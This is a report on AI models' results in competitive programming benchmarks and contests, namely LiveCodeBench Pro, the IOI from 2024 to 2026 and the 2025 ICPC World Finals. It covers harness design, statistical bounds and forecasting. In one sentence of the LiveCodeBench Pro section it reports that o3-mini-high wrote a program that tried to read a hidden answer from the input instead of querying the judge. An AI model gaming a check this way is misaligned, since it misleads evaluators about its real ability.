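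More attempts per problem raised the models' ratings, but they still solved none of the hard problems. o4-mini at its medium setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and the ability to run code. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to running code, which lets a model test its program on the examples and check a fast program against a slow, simple one.

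### Knowledge, logic and observation

Expert competitors labelled each problem with the techniques it requires, and at least one other expert checked the labels. The competitors also classified problems by their main source of difficulty. Knowledge-heavy problems need a known technique and often a long program. Logic-heavy problems need a careful step-by-step derivation. Observation-heavy problems depend on one insight and need only a short program once it is found.

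"Colouring Game", from Codeforces, is an observation-heavy problem. Each cell in a row is red or blue. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same with blue, and whoever cannot move loses. The row can have 500,000 cells, too many for a program to search every sequence of moves. A solver has to notice that the player with more cells of their own colour wins, and that if the counts are equal, only the lengths of the alternating red-blue stretches matter. Working out short stretches by brute force reveals a pattern that repeats every 34 cells, and the finished program takes about twenty lines.

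Models did well on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems, but most had ratings below 1500 on observation-heavy topics such as game theory. They were also weak on interactive problems, in which a program has to query the judge's program to discover hidden information, and o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500 on these. For one interactive problem, o3-mini-high wrote a program that tried to read the hidden answer from the input instead of querying the judge's program.

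Zheng and colleagues compared ratings by topic because solve rates can mislead when some topics are harder than others. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use "two pointers", a simple scanning technique, and 37% of those that need a segment tree, a more elaborate data structure. But its rating was much higher on segment trees (2495 against 1923) because those problems were far harder on average.

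LiveCodeBench Pro also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic but 25 fewer in the implementation. Its programs also failed the examples in the problem statement 45 more times, and running them on those examples would have revealed the failures.

### Two readings of the same models

Zheng and colleagues concluded that models' high scores came largely from precise implementation and tools, "not superior reasoning". They left open whether reasoning models were inherently limited on observation-heavy problems or would improve sharply beyond some threshold. The trade press emphasized the limits, as in PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. The abstract of the later conference version of *LiveCodeBench Pro* still gave "frontier models" a score of 0%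 on the hard tier.

*Humanity's Last Code Exam*, also from June 2025, was much more optimistic about some of the same models. It compared their scores with medal cut-offs from past contests and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached silver level at an IOI and o4-mini-high reached gold level at an ICPC World Finals. It expected models to reach gold-medal level across such contests soon, and models reached that level in live contests within months. Contamination may have inflated the scores on past contests, but even without it, medal-level scores would be compatible with LiveCodeBench Pro's zero on hard problems, because medals don't require solving the hardest problems.

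### How much a zero rules out

If a model has a chance p of solving each problem in a tier, the chance that it solves none of n problems is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The quarterly sets that laboratories use contain few hard problems. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 166 problems from the first quarter of 2025 and 167 from the second. Its percentages for easy and medium problems imply that about 17 problems in the first set and 13 in the second were hard.

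| Hard problems attempted, none solved | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 23% | 21% |
| 17 | 18% | 16% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 71 | 4.2% | 4.1% |

A model that solves almost one hard problem in ten could still score zero on 30 of them. Repeating the test on the same problems gives a better estimate of the model's chances on those problems, but is less informative about other hard problems. Zeros from 20 models are not 20 times as much evidence as a zero from one, because most of the models were much weaker than the best one.

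There was already evidence that some hard problems were within reach, since o3 had solved one rated 3400 in OpenAI's own test.

A score of zero was also roughly what one would expect from o4-mini-high's rating of 2116. Zheng and colleagues estimated ratings with the Elo formula, treating each problem as an opponent whose rating is its difficulty. Under this formula, a contestant rated 2116 has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated just above 3000, the bottom of the hard tier, and a lower chance on every harder one. Even if 71 problems were all rated just above 3000, a human contestant with this rating would solve none of them about 65% of the time. The hard-tier result was therefore weak evidence of a special barrier for models.

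The more serious limitation for a forecaster is that a score of zero doesn't show how fast a model is improving. If a model's true chance of solving a hard problem rises from 0.01% to 0.1% and then to 1%, it will probably score zero on a 30-problem test all three times.

### From zero to most of a tier

In the Elo formula, every 400 rating points multiply the odds of success by ten. This table applies it to 30 problems, all rated 3200:

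| Model's rating | Chance on each problem | Expected number solved | Chance of scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 2500 | 1.7% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 2900 | 15% | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| 3300 | 64% | 19 | almost none |
| 3700 | 95% | 28 | almost none |

The first 400 rating points of improvement would probably leave the model's score on the hard tier at zero. The next 800 would raise it to almost two thirds, and OpenAI's models had gained more than 800 points between o1 and o3.

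The medium tier had just gone through such a change. Zheng and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which solved no medium problems. o3-mini, from January 2025, solved 16.9%, and o4-mini-high, from April, solved 53.5%. This exaggerates the pace somewhat, because OpenAI already had better reasoning models than GPT-4o in November. Still, a forecaster could have learned more from the medium results than from the zeros on hard problems.

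Training may speed up the change once a model begins to succeed occasionally. Reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from a problem on which every attempt fails. *Nemotron-Cascade* therefore left out programming problems that a version of DeepSeek R1 had failed in all eight attempts. A problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would be kept less than 2% of the time, while one with a 15% chance would be kept 73% of the time.

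Real models don't follow the curve exactly. If the medium problems were spread evenly between 2000 and 3000, a rating of 2116 would imply a solve rate of about 19%, far below the 53.5% that o4-mini-high achieved. The medium problems may have been concentrated near the bottom of the range. A model's skill also likely varies between topics, which makes its overall curve flatter than the formula's. A flatter curve would let a model solve its first hard problems earlier, but it would delay a full solve because some problems would remain unsolved for longer.

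### Later scores by tier

Later reports give scores for the easy and medium tiers, or a single overall figure, but hard-tier scores are difficult to find. *Nemotron-Cascade* and its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), both report only the two lower tiers. Inspect Evals' *LiveCodeBench-Pro* adds two results for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, one of Google's faster and cheaper models:

| Model | Easy, Jan–Mar 2025 | Medium, Jan–Mar 2025 | Easy, Apr–Jun 2025 | Medium, Apr–Jun 2025 |
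|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | 26.7% | 77.3% | 21.1% |
| o4-mini-high | 85.4% | 51.7% | 84.5% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 92.1% | not reported | not reported | 60.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved about twice the share of medium problems from the second quarter that o4-mini-high did. Its score has a standard error of 6.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

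Scores depend heavily on which quarter's problems are used. The same model, o4-mini-high, scored 22 points lower on medium problems from the second quarter than on those from the first. Zheng and colleagues had already seen ratings fall in recent contests, and they suggested that problem-setters might be choosing tasks that models do badly on, to deter cheating. A new model tested on a later quarter could therefore seem like a smaller improvement than it is. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* specifies the second quarter of 2025, which makes that score easier to compare.

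Performance on the hard tier can be estimated indirectly from ratings. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a third-party list, shows 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the formula, their chances of solving a problem rated 3200 would be about 0.3%, 1.2% and 14%. The list is not very reliable, since it puts o3 at 1010, while *Nemotron-Cascade* calculated 2094. In February 2026 Google announced a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which would imply 81%. Google measured it differently, but if the rating is roughly right, models went from a score of zero to solving most problems of this difficulty in about eight months.

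Overall scores are now high too. In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues reported that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems with one attempt per problem, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro solved 78.2%. Their own small model improved from 17.6% to 71.6% after specialized training.

These figures are not comparable with the 0% from 2025, which covered only hard problems. The two quarterly sets that *Nemotron-Cascade* used had about 186 easy, 117 medium and 30 hard problems in total. A model that solved every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would score 91%. If GLM 5.2 was tested on a similar mix, it could have solved anywhere from none to all of the hard problems and still got the same score.

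### Which problems still defeat which models

Two studies from 2026 examine failures in more detail, but neither tested the strongest models of late 2026. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, the best of which was GPT-5, from August 2025. It used 83 problems from regional ICPC contests and university exams, divided into thirds by how many human teams had solved them. The models tried each problem without and then with an editorial, an expert's written explanation of the solution.

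| GPT-5's solve rate | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 92.3% | 75.0% | 37.9% |
| With an expert's editorial | 96.2% | 92.9% | 62.1% |

With the editorial, GPT-5 solved 18 of the 29 hardest problems, up from 11, so finding the algorithm was often the obstacle. But it failed on the remaining 11 even with the algorithm explained. These failures qualify the earlier finding that models are good at implementation, at least for difficult programs written in one attempt. Wrong answers were the most common failure for nearly all models, though Claude models exceeded the time limit unusually often. An expert found a serious misunderstanding of the problem in only one of 22 explanations written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

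In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. When asked to write a plan and proof first, GPT-4o solved 9.5% of Codeforces problems rated above 1900 and Claude solved 28.6%. Dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems, was among the weakest topics at this level, with GPT-4o solving none of the 15 problems and Claude solving three.

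That appears to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found that dynamic programming was one of o4-mini-high's best topics. But Jha and Jha compared solve rates within a tier running from 1901 to 3500, so their dynamic programming problems may have been harder than the others. Fifteen problems per topic is also very few, so by the 3/n rule even GPT-4o's zero is compatible with a true solve rate of up to 20%.

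The set-up also makes their scores hard to interpret. They limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, which is very little for a hard problem. When they asked for a plan and proof, Claude's compile errors rose from 9 to 31. They blame formatting, but the token limit could also have cut programs short. But they used at most three public tests per problem and chose old problems that both models could have seen in training, which would raise the scores.

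Interactive problems may remain a weakness partly because they are hard to train on. *Nemotron-Cascade* excluded them from its training set, since its grader could only compare a program's output with a stored answer. *InteractBench* is a benchmark specifically for interactive problems.

Observation-heavy problems no longer look like a fundamental barrier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon appear to have solved one, Problem E2, in November 2026. It is a game whose winner depends on a short hidden rule, much like "Colouring Game".

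## The International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 to 2026

The highest AI score reported from a live run at the IOI in 2024 was 213 points out of 600, just short of a medal. The highest in 2025 was 533, which would have come sixth, and the highest in 2026 was 535, which beat every human contestant. By the end of October 2026, two general-purpose models had earned full marks on all six of that year's problems in a test held after the contest.

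The IOI sets new problems every year under rules that barely change, which helps when comparing AI systems' scores over time. But the scores also depend on how many programs a system may submit and how hard that year's problems are, and differences in either can hide the trend.

### o1-ioi and the cost of a submission limit

In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming. Like the contestants, the system had ten hours and was allowed 50 submissions per problem.

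*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how OpenAI chose which solutions to submit. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each one. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. OpenAI's system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, until it had 256 inputs per subtask. It then grouped the solutions by their outputs, as AlphaCode had, and ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests.

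The harness submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it could use the result to check programs for harder subtasks that included it, since any program that disagreed with the accepted outputs was almost certainly wrong.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. About half of the contestants win a medal, so it narrowly missed bronze. OpenAI also calculated what the same model would have scored under other submission rules:

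| Submissions per problem | How the harness chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 on average |
| 50 | OpenAI's ranking method | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection method | 362.14 |

The gold threshold was about 360, so the model had already written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the harness could not identify them. Choosing submissions at random scored 206 points less than allowing 10,000 submissions, and OpenAI's elaborate ranking recovered 57 of those points, a little over a quarter.

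OpenAI later gave the same six problems to a version of o3 whose training data predated the contest. This time it used the full problem statements, drew only 1,024 programs per problem, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The model scored 395.64, which was 183 points more than o1-ioi had scored under the same 50-submission limit. Lifting that limit had raised o1-ioi's score by 149 points.

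### What a forecaster could have made of 2024

A forecaster with only the 2024 results could not extrapolate a trend from one contest score, but could have extrapolated from the number of submissions. Going from 50 random submissions per problem to 10,000 raised the score by about 90 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, full marks would take about 4.5 million submissions per problem, so a full solve would have seemed very remote. As with AlphaCode, this projection assumes that the model never improves.

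The score of 362 was more useful as a preview, because better selection alone could add up to about 150 points without any improvement in the model. A forecaster who reasoned this way would have expected a score near the 2024 gold threshold quite soon, and o3 soon exceeded it. But a score of 362 would have missed gold by 76 points in 2025, when the threshold rose to 438.30.

After OpenAI published o3's result in February 2025, two scores were available for the same problems. They differed by 183 points, and adding the same gain to o3's score gives a forecast of 578 for the next system. OpenAI scored 533.29 that summer, so this crude method was off by only 45 points. The forecast was this close partly by luck, because two scores from one set of problems can't show how hard the next set will be.

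### Sixth place with three complete solutions

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models in the 2025 contest and did not train one specially for it. The strongest of them had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The harness was much simpler than in 2024, with another model and a basic heuristic picking the submissions. Five of the 330 contestants scored higher than OpenAI's system.

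NVIDIA researchers soon reached gold-medal level with a model that anyone can download, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, ran it on the 2025 problems after the contest with a harness called GenCluster. They also published scores for each problem:

| Problem | Best contestant | OpenAI | GenCluster |
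|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triple Peaks | 100 | 75.29 | 87.66 |
| World Map | 100 | 93 | 72 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Migrations | 91.23 | 65 | 22.09 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Total | 591.23 | 533.29 | 446.75 |

OpenAI's system earned 89% of the points but fully solved only three of the six problems. GenCluster reached gold-medal level after fully solving one problem. Under ICPC rules, which give no partial credit, their solve rates would have been 50% and 17%. IOI points can therefore rise well before the number of problems solved does.

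GenCluster generated up to 5,000 programs per subtask and grouped them by their outputs, much as o1-ioi's harness had. It then ran a tournament in which the model compared a program from each group with programs from ten other groups and picked the better one each time. The harness submitted programs from the groups with the most wins.

The selection method greatly affected the score. With 5,000 programs per subtask and 50 submissions per problem, random choice scored 300.10 and the tournament scored 446.75. Starting with the largest groups, which had worked best for AlphaCode, scored 299.87, no better than random choice. Samadi and colleagues suggest that the IOI problems are too hard for this approach because models rarely write correct programs for them.

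GenCluster's score also rose with the number of programs per subtask, from 332.27 with 50 to 446.75 with 5,000. Writing the programs used about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament used about the same number.

OpenAI's Noam Brown expected such harnesses to become unnecessary. According to The Decoder, he suggested that by the next year the model alone might outperform any harness his team could build.

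### How NVIDIA built its 2026 system

NVIDIA's entry for 2026 still relied heavily on a harness. Ficek and colleagues first collected 22,000 problems from online platforms and from 16 families of contests over the previous two decades. For each problem, an automated pipeline gathered the statement, limits, tests and known solutions. The team kept a problem only if its tests accepted the correct solutions and rejected the incorrect ones. They also ran programs written by gpt-oss-120b against the tests, which exposed further faults such as missing files.

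The next step was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. A stronger "teacher" model wrote out its reasoning on the collected problems, and NVIDIA's models learned to imitate it. Some examples showed the teacher improving an earlier solution, because the models would have to do this in the contest. The team trained two models this way. Nano has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time, and Ultra has 550 billion, with 55 billion active.

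Nano then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,847 of the problems. It made 16 attempts at each problem in a batch and received a reward only for programs that earned full credit. Doing the same for Ultra would have taken too much compute.

The harness, called GenCorrect, works in rounds. In the first round, the model reads the whole problem, picks a subtask to aim for and writes a program. It does this 200 times in parallel. The harness discards programs that do not compile and then looks for ten that differ as much as possible from one another.

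The harness begins with one program. At each step, it finds each remaining program's closest match among those already chosen, and adds the program whose closest match is least similar to it. Suppose the harness has chosen programs A and B. Program C is 0.9 similar to A and 0.2 to B, while program D is 0.5 similar to both. C's closest match is at 0.9 and D's is at 0.5, so the harness adds D. After choosing ten programs, it groups each of the others with the chosen program it most resembles and submits one program from each group.

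Within a group, the harness gives priority to programs that look complete and are fairly long, though these traits are only weak evidence of correctness. Variety matters more at this stage, because ten different programs may earn several subtasks and give the model more to learn from, while ten near-copies would probably all earn the same one.

The judge returns a score for each subtask, and the harness records the best so far:

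A_r(t) = max(A_(r−1)(t), best score on subtask t in round r)

The contest combines a contestant's submissions in the same way. In the next round, the model receives this record, along with the maximum score for each subtask and a few of the earlier programs. It picks a subtask that hasn't yet earned full points and writes another 200 programs. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the contest's limit of 50.

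o1-ioi's harness had used the judge's verdicts mainly to drop solved subtasks and filter programs that already existed. GenCorrect gives the scores to the model itself, which can then write better programs. It also needs far fewer of them, about 1,000 per problem instead of 10,000 per subtask.

### Training, sampling and feedback

Tests on the 2025 problems give a rough idea of what each part contributed. These are average scores out of 600:

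| Programs and submissions per problem | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| One program, before the extra training | 130 | 273 |
| One program, after it | 291 | 304 |
| 200 programs, 10 submissions (one round) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| 200 programs, no submission limit | 461 | 505 |
| 1,000 programs, 50 submissions (five rounds) | 468.2 | 502.0 |

Training helped the smaller model, Nano, the most. Fine-tuning added 150 points to its one-program score, and reinforcement learning added another 11. Ultra was already much stronger and gained only about 31 points from fine-tuning, but the harness then raised its score by almost 200.

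The last four rounds added 108 points for Nano and 158 for Ultra. These gains can't all be credited to the judge's feedback, because each round also adds 200 new programs and ten more submissions. A fairer test would run all five rounds without showing the model any scores, but Ficek and colleagues do not report one.

With no submission limit, submitting all 200 programs from a single batch gives about the same score as five rounds of GenCorrect. GenCorrect therefore needs a quarter as many submissions to reach about that score, but it generates five times as many programs.

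These scores might overstate the system's ability. Ficek and colleagues removed the 2025 problems from their own training data, but the base and teacher models date from after that contest, so those models' training data could have included its solutions. The team also used the 2025 problems to choose the settings for 2026. Neither issue affected the live run.

### The live run in August 2026

The team made several changes to Ultra and its harness for the contest. They switched to a better teacher, GLM-5.2, which raised the one-program score on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4% of the available points. They then stored the model's numbers in a less precise four-bit format. Together with other speed settings, this lowered the score to 52.8% but let each chip generate text 3.7 times as fast.

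Extra rounds had been bringing smaller gains, so in the fifth round the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, a deliberate trade of quality for quantity. It ranked the programs by running them on test inputs that the model had generated, and submitted the best ten. At its peak, the system used 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors.

The contest in Tashkent had 386 contestants from 97 countries, according to Euronews' *From code to reasoning* (2026). Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA's system scored 535.4, 37 points more than Xu and 174 above the gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the best human on any set of IOI problems.

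The margin over Xu could have been luck. Five later runs with the standard version of GenCorrect averaged about 522 points but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest would have finished about three points behind Xu. The system also had hundreds of processors while Xu had one computer, although the limits on time and submissions were the same.

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a score from a live run at IOI 2026, although OpenAI took part in 2024 and 2025. AI systems are not officially ranked. According to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), one company took part on site under supervision in 2025 and four took part remotely. OpenAI was one of the remote participants. Several national delegations were angry at how little they had heard about the plan, but a clear majority said in an informal vote that they were "mostly okay" with it.

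The rules IOI (2025) drafted for the companies relied on an honour system for remote entries and delayed all AI results by a week so that they would not distract from the students' achievements. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) record that the organisers had still not agreed to hold an AI contest in 2026 and that they set up a working group to plan one.

A forecast question about whether an AI will "win" the IOI has to specify whether unofficial runs count. NVIDIA's result would settle the question as "Yes" if they do and leave it open otherwise.

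### Full marks without feedback

The company Vals AI tests models on 18 IOI problems from three years, including 2026. Each model works inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with the files a contestant would receive and no access to the public internet. It can compile programs and test them on the examples or its own inputs, but it cannot submit anything to the judge while it works. It has to decide when its program is good enough, and only the final version is scored.

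This is stricter than the contest, where contestants see their scores and can resubmit. Even so, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 100% in the results of 29 October 2026, which requires full marks on every problem. If the other two years are 2024 and 2025, as seems likely, both models fully solved "Migrations", which no contestant had done.

The table lists 46 models. These nine give an idea of the spread, with costs and times that Vals AI reports per test, apparently meaning per problem:

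| Model | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | $5.31 | 24 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | $6.50 | 32 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | $1.26 | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | $4.35 | 17 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | $7.98 | 62 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.61% | $2.70 | 31 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.83% | $1.25 | 12 min |
| Ember-1 | 46.33% | $24.46 | 107 min |
| Mercury 2.5 | 2.44% | $0.16 | 4 min |

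Only six models scored above 90%, and the median was about 53%. More expensive models did not reliably score higher. Ember-1, the most expensive model in the table, cost about 19 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored less than half as high. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $12.89 per test and scored 45%, and some of that money was wasted. On 13 of the 18 problems, it used its entire output allowance on reasoning before writing any code, and the harness had to restart or continue its turn.

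At these prices, Gemini 4 Argon could attempt a whole olympiad for about $32. Three problems would take it about 73 minutes on average, well within the five hours of a contest day. Computation has fallen sharply since 2025. GPT-6 Astra used about 960,000 tokens per problem, or 5.8 million for six. GenCluster had used about 14.6 billion on one year's problems, roughly 2,500 times as many, and scored 446.75 points. A token can take much more computation in one model than in another, but that is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

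Brown's expectation held up well. These two models scored 100% with an ordinary coding agent in the year he had suggested, so a special harness could not have improved their score.

Vals AI includes problems from several years to check for contamination, since the 2026 problems came out only after developers had trained the models in the table. Many models scored lowest on the 2026 set, but this is weak evidence of contamination because human scores were also low that year. The check is more informative for the two leading models, which could not have earned full marks on the 2026 problems by memorizing them.

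The test was not run during the contest, but it supports the claim that a model can fully solve IOI 2026 under similar conditions. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a model could solve all 18 problems even if it would usually lose points at the next olympiad. If its successes were independent, a model with an 85% chance of fully solving each problem would solve all 18 about 5% of the time, but it would have only a 38% chance of full marks on the next six.

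### When the scores are plotted as a trend

The three live results look quite different once the human scores are next to them:

| Year | System | Score | Gold threshold | Margin over gold | Best contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI's o1-ioi | 213 | about 360 | −147 | not compared here |
| 2025 | OpenAI's general models | 533.29 | 438.30 | +95 | 591.23 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Ultra with GenCorrect | 535.4 | 361.12 | +174 | 498.27 |

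Vals AI reported two full scores on the 2026 problems less than three months after the contest. Progress in raw points had seemed to stop after 2025. The score rose by 2.1 points from 2025 to 2026, which left it 64.6 points short of full marks. At that pace, reaching full marks would have taken about another 31 years.

The plateau is false partly because the 2026 problems were harder, at least for people. The gold threshold fell by 77 points and the best human score by 93. The share of contestants who receive gold hardly changes, so such a large fall is more likely to come from harder problems than from weaker contestants. The organisers had trouble finding good easy problems for 2026, according to IOI, and a shortage of those would lower nearly everyone's score. The last two results also come from different companies. NVIDIA built its system from its own models and an openly available teacher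 model, so another laboratory might have scored higher that August.

Measuring each score against the gold threshold removes the plateau, since the margin rises every year. But this correction assumes that a harder year for students is equally hard for a model. Ultra's results cast some doubt on that, because with the standard version of GenCorrect it averaged 502 on the 2025 problems and 522 on the 2026 problems, while human scores fell sharply. The better teacher may explain the rise, if the team used the contest version of the model for the later runs. In either case, the margin over human contestants does not show how close a system is to full marks.

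It is safer to compare systems on the same problems, as OpenAI did when it gave the 2024 set to o3. This works only if the submission rules are also the same. The gain between 2024 and 2025 is 171 points when measured from o1-ioi's score with 10,000 submissions, but 320 when measured from its score with 50.

The submission limit can change which model seems better. After one round of GenCorrect on the 2025 problems, with ten submissions, Nano led Ultra by 17 points. After five rounds, with 50 submissions, Ultra led by 34. Vals AI faced a similar problem when it stopped letting models check their scores as they worked on its benchmark. It moved the old results to a separate table because they were no longer comparable with the new ones.

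## The 2025 ICPC World Finals: twelve problems out of twelve

OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems within the five hours at the ICPC World Finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September 2025, the first time an AI had solved every problem in an elite contest. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, and the best of the 139 university teams solved eleven. A year later, strong openly available models solved only about eight of the same problems with one program per problem, so the perfect score is a poor guide to what a typical model could do in a typical run.

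### The two live runs

OpenAI used general-purpose reasoning models and did not train any of them specifically for the ICPC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 wrote the accepted programs for eleven problems. It struggled with the last problem, which the experimental model solved on the ninth submission.

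The system's first submission was correct on the other eleven problems, as a contestant noted in a Codeforces discussion that jonathanirvings started. The eight rejected programs added 160 minutes of penalty time, but that didn't affect the system's place, because penalties only break ties. With a single submission per problem, it would have solved eleven, as many as the best human team.

Gemini started ten minutes after the teams. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. It solved no more in the last two hours. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. Gemini made 17 submissions for its ten problems, and its total time of 677 minutes would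 have put it second.

ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not examine the system that produced them. OpenAI also submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge. Some contestants doubted that the two companies had worked under the same conditions. One quoted a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and another asked how many programs the systems had generated. Neither company seems to have published that number, so nobody can express either result as an n@k score.

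### Problem C

No team solved Problem C, but Gemini solved it within half an hour. The problem describes a network of ducts that carries liquid to several reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the program has to find the settings that fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many settings, so the program cannot try them all.

In an invented network with two reservoirs of equal size, A and B, liquid reaches a station at 10 litres a minute and can leave through a left or a right duct. If it all goes left, A receives 9 litres a minute and B receives 1. If it all goes right, A receives 2 and B receives 8. The slower reservoir determines when both are full, so the best choice is to send three sevenths of the liquid left and the rest right, which gives each reservoir 5 litres a minute. Such fractions are hard to find directly in a large network.

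Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority, treated as the value of a litre delivered there, with all priorities adding up to 1. Once the priorities are fixed, the problem is much easier because each station can send all its liquid through the duct that yields the most value. The program works backwards from the reservoirs and reuses the values it has already calculated, a technique called dynamic programming. With priorities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the left duct yields 7.4 and the right duct 3.2, so the best total is 7.4.

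That total is also an upper limit on how fast the slower reservoir can fill, since a weighted average is never below its smallest member. Equal priorities reduce this limit to 5. The minimax theorem, from game theory, guarantees that the lowest limit over all priorities equals the best rate that any setting of the ducts can achieve. The program can therefore search for the priorities that minimize the limit instead of the best settings.

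This search is manageable because the limit, plotted against the priorities, is shaped like a bowl. Gemini used ternary search, which compares the limit at points one third and two thirds of the way along a range and discards the outer third next to the point with the higher limit. In the example, the limit is 6 when A's priority is one third and about 6.3 when it is two thirds, so the program discards priorities above two thirds and repeats. With three reservoirs there are two priorities to choose, so the program runs one search inside another. Forty steps of each search would take 6,400 passes over the network and narrow each range about ten-million-fold.

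The individual techniques are well known, and the difficult part is seeing that a question about ducts can become a question about priorities. In this respect it resembles the observation-heavy problems on which Zheng and colleagues had found most models weak three months earlier. A specialist might recognise the problem as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and use existing software to solve it. But contestants can use only a programming language's standard library, one of several constraints listed in *The Future of ICPC Problems* (Vouga, 2025), so they would have had to write a fast enough solver themselves.

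The hardest problem for the teams was probably not the hardest for OpenAI's system. One contestant in the Codeforces discussion understood OpenAI to say that GPT-5 solved Problem C. If so, the winning team solved the problem that took OpenAI's system nine submissions, since that team solved every problem except C.

### Pachocki's prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former finalist, predicted in a welcome note for the contest brochure that AI would "eventually" be able to "solve even the hardest contest problems that we've seen yet". OpenAI and Google announced their results on 17 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). The results showed that AI had solved the contest's hardest problems on the day the teams attempted them.

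The prediction also covers the hardest problems from all earlier contests, so a result on twelve problems can't settle it. The prediction was sound, but it gave no date, so a year of slow progress could not have proved it wrong, and it would not have helped anyone estimate when a full solve would happen. Pachocki also presumably knew how OpenAI's models had done at the IOI that summer.

### How much one full solve proves

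OpenAI's result proves that an AI system could solve these twelve problems in five hours, because nobody passes the hidden tests for so many hard problems by guessing. But one contest is weak evidence about how often the system would solve every problem at other contests. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single full solve rules out only chances below 5% per contest. Ten full solves in a row would rule out chances below 74%.

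OpenAI's result at the IOI that summer is a reason for caution. The Decoder reports that the same models had earned a gold-level score there, but OpenAI's system fully solved only three of the six problems. One contestant suggested that ICPC problems suit AI better. The contests' designs may explain part of the difference. Vouga notes that an ICPC problem set must keep even the weakest teams occupied for five hours, so it has to include some fairly easy problems. The IOI can instead give weaker contestants easy subtasks within a hard problem.

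Ficek and colleagues later tested other models on the same twelve problems. They averaged the single-program results over 1,000 runs, and the results with GenCorrect, their harness for repeated correction, over five. This table converts their percentages into problems solved:

| System | Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nano | One program per problem | 6.1 |
| NVIDIA's Ultra | One program per problem | 6.9 |
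| GLM 5.2 | One program per problem | 7.9 (65.7%) |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | One program per problem | 8.4 (69.6%) |
| NVIDIA's Nano | Repeated correction | 9.4 |
| NVIDIA's Ultra | Repeated correction | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | One live run, 17 submissions | 10 |
| Best human team | The contest itself | 11 |
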